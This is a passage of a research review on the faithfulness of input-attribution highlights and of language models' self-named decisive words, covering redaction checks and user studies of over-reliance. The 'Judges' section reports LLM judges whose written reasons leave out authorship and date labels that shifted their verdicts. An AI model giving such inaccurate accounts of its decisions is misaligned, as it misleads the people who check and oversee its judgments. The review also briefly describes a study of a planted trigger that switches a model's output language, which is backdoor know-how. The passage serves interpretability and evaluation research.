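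MechLight also uses information that the other methods lack, since it needs the rival answer to choose a head. In ordinary use, nobody has prepared a rival answer, and a user who already knew that "Newport" came from memory and "Ankara" from the passage wouldn't need a highlight to identify the source.

Every method did worse on long passages. With two long passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second one, nearer the question, while the two attention-based methods favoured the first. Swapping the passages did not remove the pattern, which could come from the models, the methods or both. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured this kind of position bias, as well as bias towards particular words, in two transformers. They found that a model with a strong bias of one kind had a weak bias of the other.

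Sun and colleagues also read 50 failures from each data set, cases where the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was not among the top five highlighted tokens. Some highlights were on punctuation or words like "The". With long passages, they were often on names next to the answer. In two of the data sets, about half the failures had highlights on the question.

### High deletion scores, little information about the source

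Integrated gradients and attention did poorly in these tests. Sun and colleagues say both methods score high on faithfulness, but the published scores only partly support that claim. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for short questions about capitals with one contradicting passage. These scores can exceed 1 because the researchers calculated them from the logarithm of the probability.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
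|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 122.7 | 113.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 118.0 | 114.5 |
| Attention | 127.9 | 96.4 |
| MechLight | 119.3 | 104.2 |

Attention scored best for Qwen and worst for Pythia, and the reverse was true of integrated gradients. MechLight came third for both. A high deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee that a highlight reveals the source, but we can't conclude from these scores that the two qualities are generally opposed. The paper suggests elsewhere that they may be linked, because ablation does fairly well on both.

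A highlight could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a method always highlights the words "capital of" in the question. Deleting them would ruin the answer whether the model took it from the passage or from memory, so comprehensiveness would be high. But the highlight would be the same in both cases, so it wouldn't show which source the model used.

### From planted causes to natural ones

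A planted token determines the label by itself every time, whereas natural evidence is usually spread over many words, several of which could support the same answer. Even the actor names were artificially consistent, but Eshuijs and colleagues also tried a weaker clue, a name that occurred in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label in only 80% of its appearances. It still lowered accuracy by 4 points when it suggested the wrong label. A method that reliably finds #0 might miss an influence that small.

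The context tests also cover a narrow range of cases. Each answer is short and comes from one source, and the passage always contradicts the model's memory. In practice a document often agrees with what the model already knows, and then nobody knows which one it used. Results from these tests may not hold for ordinary documents. On a related problem, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CUB*, tested techniques that change how much a model relies on supplied text, and many did better on simple artificial data than on natural examples.

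Other researchers build models whose inner workings they know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that converts a readable program into the weights of a transformer. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that, unlike trained models, these have mostly zero weights and no features in superposition. It instead trains transformers to contain a chosen circuit while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinary models. It measures how well methods find circuits, so it doesn't directly test highlights.

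*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a planted trigger that switches a language model's output to French. It scores sparse-autoencoder features instead of words. In layer 31 of a model with 8 billion parameters, three features were among the 20 highest-scoring on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The paper uses this layer to illustrate that a feature in a late layer can score high because it helps produce French words, even if changing it doesn't control the trigger's effect. The paper therefore treats attribution only as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that remove or strengthen the features.

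## When a language model names the decisive words itself

Attribution methods need gradients or many runs on altered texts. A chatbot user can simply ask the model instead. For example, the user gives the model a film review, asks whether the review is positive or negative, and then asks which words decided the answer. For "not bad, enjoyable", the model might list all three words.

Asking the model to name the decisive words works even when a company keeps the model's weights secret. It takes only one extra reply, however long the text is. The result is a short list of words, with no scores to interpret or cut-off to choose.

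Nothing in ordinary training makes a model's list of decisive words accurate. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote, and later training rewards replies that people find helpful. Neither stage compares the listed words with the words that change the model's answer. A model can do well in both by listing the words a person would have picked, which makes the list plausible but not necessarily faithful.

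*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has no access to the process behind its answers, because it generates an explanation in the same way as any other text. That seems too strong when the explanation comes in the same conversation as the answer. While a transformer writes its list of decisive words, its attention heads can still read from the vectors that led to the answer, although training does little to make the model use them. In a new conversation those vectors are gone, and the only link between the explanation and the original answer is that the same weights process the same text.

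### Hiding the words and asking again

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a check that needs only a chat interface. These are the researchers who developed masked fine-tuning. The check uses three separate conversations:

1. The model classifies a text. The prompt warns that some words may be redacted and allows four answers: positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
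2. The model lists the most important words, chosen so that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
3. A program replaces the listed words with the marker REDACTED, and the model classifies the result using the first prompt again.

The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text. The conversations have to be separate because a model with its own list still in the conversation could simply give an answer that fits the list. Madsen and colleagues also discarded every text the model had initially misclassified.

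Results varied widely among the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models tested, all from 2023. The Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters did well on simple artificial stories and on judging whether one statement follows from another, but not on film reviews. Mistral, a tenth the size of that Llama 2 model, did far better on film reviews than any other model tested. The small Llama 2 and Falcon models did very poorly.

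Rewording the prompts made little difference to the large Llama 2, even when they asked what "a human" would conclude instead of what "you" would conclude. The model may therefore have been answering a question about the text in general rather than about its own decision.

The check can reject a good answer. If the toy classifier named "enjoyable", that answer would fail the check even though the word raised the score. Hiding the word would still leave a 0.73 probability of "positive", because "not bad" is enough on its own.

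In a related test, the model edits the text to reverse its own answer, but it can pass with a useless explanation. In one example, Llama 2 was told to turn a negative review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly into a positive one with as few edits as possible. It rewrote nearly the whole review and passed because it then classified the new version as positive, but the rewrite doesn't show which of the original words had mattered.

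### Comparisons with random and human choices

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared the words a model named as decisive with other selections of the same length. They hid each selection and counted how often the model's answer changed. The table covers models they had first fine-tuned on two tasks, judging how two sentences relate (e-SNLI) and identifying a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

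| Hidden words | e-SNLI: Mistral 7B | e-SNLI: Llama 2 7B | e-SNLI: Llama 3 8B | Biographies: Mistral 7B | Biographies: Llama 2 7B | Biographies: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own list | 16% | 33% | 22% | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| Top words by gradient × embedding | 41% | 46% | 46% | 17% | 17% | 19% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Words people marked | 50% | 50% | 51% | 14% | 20% | 22% |
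| Whole input | 69% | 57% | 81% | 85% | 73% | 73% |

On e-SNLI, hiding the words that Mistral and Llama 3 named had less effect than hiding random words. One reason may be that models sometimes list too few words, or words that aren't in the text, so the program hides fewer words. On the biographies, the models' own lists clearly beat random words but not the gradient method.

Before fine-tuning, only the biographies allowed a fair test, because on the other tasks the models mostly gave the same answer whatever the input. Hiding the whole input changed fewer than 2% of Mistral's and Llama 2's answers on those tasks. On the biographies, hiding the words that the original Llama 3 named changed 37% of its answers, compared with 29% for the words chosen by the best attribution method.

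Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion with four models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Hiding the words a model named lowered the probability of the correct answer at least as much as hiding words that people had marked, and often more than hiding the top words from attribution methods. But they searched the self-named and human-marked words for the most influential ones and hid those first, and they did not do this for the attribution rankings. When they hid the self-named words in random order, the effect was much weaker. The lists evidently contained influential words, but a user given such a list can't tell which ones they are.

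They also measured plausibility, meaning agreement with people, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film-review sentences, between 0.12 and 0.48 for news articles about forced labour, and between 0.12 and 0.24 for evidence about climate claims. The last range is less poor than it looks, because the human annotators reached only 0.36 among themselves on the climate texts.

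### Larger models and special training

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to over 70 billion parameters, to edit texts so that the models' own answers would change. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence.

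Some of this improvement may come from better writing. A model that can write a convincing negative review will usually pass the test, even if it can't tell which words made its first answer positive. Requiring the models to name the key evidence before editing made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. Their edits became smaller and overlapped more with the human marks, but changed the models' answers less often.

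*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that one model predicted another's behaviour more accurately when it had the other model's free-text explanation. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The benefit grew with model size among Qwen 3 models, but there was no clear trend among proprietary ones.

Models can also learn to name influential words. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid each word of a text in turn to find the one whose absence most lowered the probability of the model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. For a 7-billion-parameter model classifying the sentiment of tweets, hiding the named word changed 12% of answers before training and 30% afterwards. Hiding the most influential word, found by trying them all, changed only 34%, so the low starting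 figure is partly due to the one-word limit. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead had almost no effect. Models trained only to name words also became better at editing a text to reverse their answer, which suggests they had learned more than a format.

### Sentence rankings for classroom transcripts

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, studied longer texts: transcripts of 15-minute segments of elementary mathematics lessons. Experts had rated the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. Eight small transformers, fine-tuned on these ratings, and nine prompted language models predicted the ratings of 1,230 test segments. For the small models, Shapley values ranked the sentences. The language models each named their own ten most influential sentences. The researchers then deleted the top ten one at a time and had the same model rate the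 transcript again. They repeated this with random sentences of similar length for six of the models:

| Model | Ranking | Average fall per deletion | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | Shapley | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | Shapley | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | Shapley | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | its own | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | its own | 0.017 | −0.008 |
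| Mistral Small | its own | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The average fall across all the models was 0.018 for Shapley rankings and 0.017 for self-named sentences, and the largest fall came from Qwen3's own ranking. These results don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that Shapley rankings are substantially more faithful. The averages also let rises cancel out falls, so a ranking that correctly found both good and bad feedback could score close to zero.

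The two kinds of ranking had only one or two of their top ten sentences in common. When the researchers tested each ranking on the other kind of model, deleting the language models' choices had little effect on the small models. That is unsurprising, because only the Shapley values came from the small models. Deleting the top Shapley sentence often shifted a language model's rating at once, which is better evidence for Shapley values.

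The study has no Shapley rankings for the language models themselves, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking method from the effect of the model. The small models are also odd ones to explain, because their average error was between 0.96 and 1.00 points, and always giving the median rating would have had an error of 0.96. The language models' errors were larger, from 1.02 to 1.98.

### Judges and the labels they leave out

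Developers often use language models as judges that compare two texts and explain their verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of equivalent summaries. They changed only the labels that attributed each summary to a language model or an older program. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the judges' explanations changed considerably. In Mistral 7B, about 43% of these explanations leaned towards the label shown, compared with at most about 10% in three of the other judges. The explanations were probably adapting to the labels, although a judge could in principle reach the same verdict for different reasons.

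In another test, the judges first saw swapped labels and then the true ones. They reversed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when a judge had to write notes quoting the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone. This resembles a selector followed by a predictor, but without the guarantee that the verdict depends only on the selected text. The prompt only instructs the judge to ignore everything else, and the published template still includes the summaries and their labels.

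In two related studies, *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels about authorship or date shifted language models' verdicts, but the models rarely or never mentioned these labels in their written reasons. The labels were words in the prompt, so a faithful list of decisive words would have to include them.

### When the model responds to the hiding

A changed answer in the hide-and-ask-again check doesn't prove that the hidden words mattered. The prompt mentions redactions and includes "unknown" as a possible answer, so a model might choose it whenever a text contains several markers. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive either. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed. They add that models may be sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt or refuse to answer. More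 generally, texts with missing words are unlike normal inputs, which adds to these problems.

Madsen and colleagues defend the marker by noting that the results were similar when the model redacted the text itself. They reason that text a model has written should be familiar to it. But both versions contain the marker, so a model that reacts to the marker would give similar results in both.

Hiding the same number of random words is a better control. In the comparison by Fayyaz and colleagues, hiding random words changed about 27% of the answers on e-SNLI but at most 5% on the biographies, so the same raw score would mean different things on the two tasks. Repeating the check with different ways of hiding words, such as deleting them or substituting neutral ones, would also help. So would running each version several times, because chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt.

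### What would be evidence of a shared computation

Even with perfect controls, passing the check wouldn't prove that a model has access to the reasons for its own decisions. Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass by imitating people well both when it classifies the text and when it picks the words. If people and the model both rely on "enjoyable", the model can name that word from general knowledge of film reviews alone.

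To rule this out, one can compare how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well it predicts another model's. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what happens to their own outputs when part of the input is removed, and also training each to predict the other's results. If a model predicts its own results better than an equally capable model trained on the same results, it is probably using something beyond general knowledge of texts.

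Decisive words that nobody would guess are also informative. If a model relied on a planted token or an actor's name and listed it without a hint, it couldn't have done so just by imitating human choices. The judges failed a similar test by leaving out the labels.

The list of words a model names should also change when the reasons for its answer change. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned models, which made them much more accurate on e-SNLI. The words that gradients picked out then matched the words people had marked more closely. The words the models named matched them less closely, with the overlap score for Llama 3 falling from 43 to 30. This is evidence against the answers and lists coming from a shared computation in those models.

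*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes a way to score how much each input token contributed to the probability of a whole generated text. One could use it to compare the tokens that contributed most to a model's answer with those that contributed most to its list of decisive words. A match would be weak evidence that the list is accurate, because a model that lists "enjoyable" has probably copied the word from the review. That token would therefore score high for the list whatever had produced the answer.

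An intervention inside the model would be more convincing. Suppose researchers found the neurons through which "not bad" raises the probability of "positive", and switched them off only while the model computed its answer. If "not bad" then disappeared from the model's list of decisive words, but stayed on it when they instead switched off other neurons that affect the answer just as much, the list would depend on the computation that produced the answer.

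## What people infer from highlighted words and whether it helps them

Many of the experiments above scored a model's highlights against words that people had marked. Researchers first collected these marks to train better classifiers and later used them to judge explanations.

### Marks as training data and as a standard

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people mark the phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. They told annotators to mark enough phrases to be convincing, but not to hunt for every one. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with eight or nine phrases in each.

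They used the marks by deleting a marked phrase from a review and training the classifier to be more confident about the full review than about the shortened one. This is close to the reverse of a deletion test, because it makes the marked words matter to the model instead of checking whether they do. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, did something similar with a neural network that weighted each sentence by how likely a person was to mark it.

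People differ in how much text they mark. When four annotators worked on the same reviews, the least thorough marked 5 phrases per review and the most thorough marked 11. About 80% of the least thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with one of the most thorough annotator's, but only 40% overlapped in the other direction. A model that reproduced one annotator's marks perfectly could therefore score poorly against another's.

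The usual overlap scores are

precision = marked words in the highlight / all words in the highlight

recall = marked words in the highlight / all marked words

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people mark "not bad" in the toy review and a method highlights "not" and "enjoyable". Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.5. For a ranking without a cut-off, researchers use *average precision*. They go down the list, compute the precision each time they reach a marked word, and average the results. Leaving one word out ranks the words as "not", "enjoyable", "bad", so the precision is 1 at "not" and 2/3 at "bad", and the average is 0.83. The Shapley ranking puts "enjoyable" first and gets 0.58.

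The 0.83 is only slightly better than chance, since a random order scores 0.81 on average when two of three words are marked. An overlap score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a random highlight.

Even a score well above chance is evidence only of plausibility. For the program that looks only for a comma, the faithful highlight would score zero. If a model decides for a bad reason, its highlight *should* fall somewhere people don't expect, and developers need the highlight most in those cases. A low overlap could mean either that the model is using the wrong words or that the method has misreported which words it uses.

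Developers can also train for plausibility directly. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) describes a text classifier whose attention weights were trained on human marks. People judged that the passages it selected supported its decisions better than those selected by a classifier with ordinary attention. Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal. They argue that a user wants to understand a decision and gains nothing from being persuaded that it was right, especially when it was wrong. They call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

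### Single words, pairs and phrases

The format of a highlight also affects its scores. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared three formats on tasks where the model reads two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. The formats highlight single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each text, or pairs of longer spans. To find the spans, the researchers grouped strongly linked tokens and averaged the scores of the pairs inside each group.

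They tested BERT and BART, another transformer, on fact-checking and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They produced each format with three methods (Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients), which makes 12 comparisons across the two models and two tasks. A span contains more words than a token, so they gave every format the same total number of words.

Single tokens were the most comprehensive in 7 of the 12 comparisons and token pairs in the other 5. Span pairs were the most sufficient in 7 of the 12. Sun and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first model's answers using the highlights. Span pairs helped it most in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 F1 points.

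For agreement with people, the table gives the average precision of the best of the three methods, with the score of random highlights in brackets:

| Model and task | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, inference | 77.6 (76.3) | 79.6 (75.0) | 78.3 (77.0) |
| BERT, fact-checking | 61.1 (63.1) | 70.5 (65.9) | 72.2 (67.5) |
| BART, inference | 73.7 (73.3) | 86.1 (75.3) | 82.8 (70.0) |
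| BART, fact-checking | 59.4 (60.9) | 71.0 (68.1) | 70.2 (69.5) |

Single tokens did no better than chance on fact-checking, and several of the other scores were only a few points above chance. Span pairs had a clearer lead when the test was whether a method linked the same parts of the two texts as people did. For BERT on the inference task, span pairs scored 57.4 and token pairs scored 37.0.

Sun and colleagues conclude that span pairs are the best format on most measures, but that comprehensiveness trades off against agreement with people. Part of this trade-off probably arises because people mark whole phrases, including small words that the model may hardly use. When the number of highlighted words is fixed, these small words take the place of more influential ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model's real reasons tend to look strange to people. It does suggest that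 a developer who picks a format by its agreement with people may lose some comprehensiveness without noticing.

### What readers add to a highlight

A highlight doesn't show how the model used the words, so the reader has to infer this. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this with how people explain each other's behaviour by intentions as well as causes, for example by saying that someone drank the water because she was thirsty. They argue that readers attribute intentions to a model in the same way, and that an explanation misleads if the model doesn't behave as the attributed intention implies.

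They describe two main ways to read a highlight. It could be a *summary*, meaning the model first picked out the useful parts of the text and then decided from those alone. Or it could be *evidence*, meaning the model decided first, possibly from the whole text, and then picked out words that support the decision.

The choice of highlighted words matters to someone who wants to dispute a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that both rate a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only "nice", while the other highlights a selection that summarizes the review. Suppose a user claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision. Nobody could check this with the first model, because its decision was obviously based on more than a single word of praise. With the second, the claim seems checkable, since the user can look for sturdiness in the summary.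 But this works only if the model based its decision on the summary, which the highlight can't show.

Models that select words before predicting don't guarantee either reading, because the selector may already have made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative predicts first and guarantees only the evidence reading.

Zaidan and colleagues found a case in which two annotators highlighted overlapping text for opposite reasons. One considered a review positive and marked a passage that begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", while the other considered the review negative and marked part of the same passage. The first was presumably thinking of "the movie all comes together" and the second of the "numerous flaws". The same thing happened with a sentence that called a film "an incredibly difficult chamber drama", which can be praise or a warning.

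Even a reader who knows the label can't always tell how the model reached it. If a model labels the first review positive and highlights the whole passage, it may have treated "even with" as making the flaws less important, or it may have ignored "even with" and given "comes together" more weight than "flaws". These two processes would handle "Even with its many charms, the movie falls flat" differently, so a reader who guesses the wrong one will sometimes mispredict the model's answer.

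### Predicting what the model will do

A model is *simulatable* to the extent that a person can predict its outputs. A good explanation should make those predictions more accurate, and Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In *forward simulation*, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see one input with its output and explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

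Such a test is easy to get wrong. LIME's explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so showing it for a test input gives away the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore never explained the inputs for which people had to predict the model's output. They also measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations. They made sure the model was wrong on half of the inputs, because otherwise people could do well by giving the correct label and ignoring the model.

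Students with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. On film reviews, they predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of almost 10 points either way. None of the five methods tested had a clear effect on text when the two kinds of test were combined. When the model predicted income from a table of personal data, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 points.

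Two examples show when highlights help a reader predict the model's answer and when they don't. In the first, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" the largest positive weights. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept those two words, so it was reasonable to expect the same answer, and the model gave it. In the second, "A bittersweet film" became "A teary film", with two more words changed, and the model switched to negative even though LIME had given all the changed words tiny weights. LIME calculates its weights by deleting words, so they don't show what happens when a word is replaced.

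People's ratings of the explanations were not a useful guide to whether the explanations helped them. LIME had the highest average rating on text, 4.8 out of 7, but it barely helped. Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's behavior better after seeing explanations they rated highly, though their data could not rule out a modest link.

The study is old, and its text model was a small recurrent network. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested current kinds of explanation, but used a language model instead of people to make the predictions. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered a question about a passage. GPT-5-mini saw the passage, the question and the answer, then predicted the same model's answer to a second question about the passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without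 an explanation of the first answer.

Some explanations put attribution scores into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The others were in the model's own words. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
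| Top word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Showing people single words did not help here, much as with the film reviews in Hase and Bansal's study, but showing them whole sentences helped a good deal. Rewriting the attributions in smoother prose removed most of the benefit.

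Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by 18 points on average for those of the other two models. So most of the large gain came from information about the passage that would help in predicting any model, rather than from learning how Llama works. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded.

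### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most users want to know whether to accept a model's answer and have no interest in predicting what the model will do. The danger is *over-reliance*, which means accepting a wrong answer.

*HoT* (2025) tests whether highlights help people when a language model writes them itself. The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the places in its answer where it uses them. In the user study, 63 students had up to two minutes to check each answer to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them.

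| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights worked faster but caught far fewer errors. They seem to have become more willing to accept any answer. *HoT* defends the highlights by arguing that, in practice, models are right more often than wrong. By the figures above, highlights would raise a checker's overall accuracy if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. But people usually check answers to catch the wrong ones, and the highlights made them much worse at that.

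Highlights from attribution methods may have a similar effect. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier fact-checking studies in which such highlights did little to help people judge claims but could lead them to follow demonstrably wrong advice.

Their own experiment used written explanations instead of highlights. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents the verdict was based on. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third read no explanation. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

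Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. When asked what they had based a decision on, they named the documents 68% of the time, the explanation 52% and the model's certainty 31%. Those who trusted the system less tended to use the documents more, and those who trusted it more tended to use the explanations.

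The explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Reading less saves time when the explanation is accurate, but fewer people would notice if it misrepresented a document.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people evaluate the verdicts critically. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them. Participants also complained that the documents didn't name their sources. Some judged reliability by whether a text contained statistics, which is a poor substitute for knowing who wrote it.
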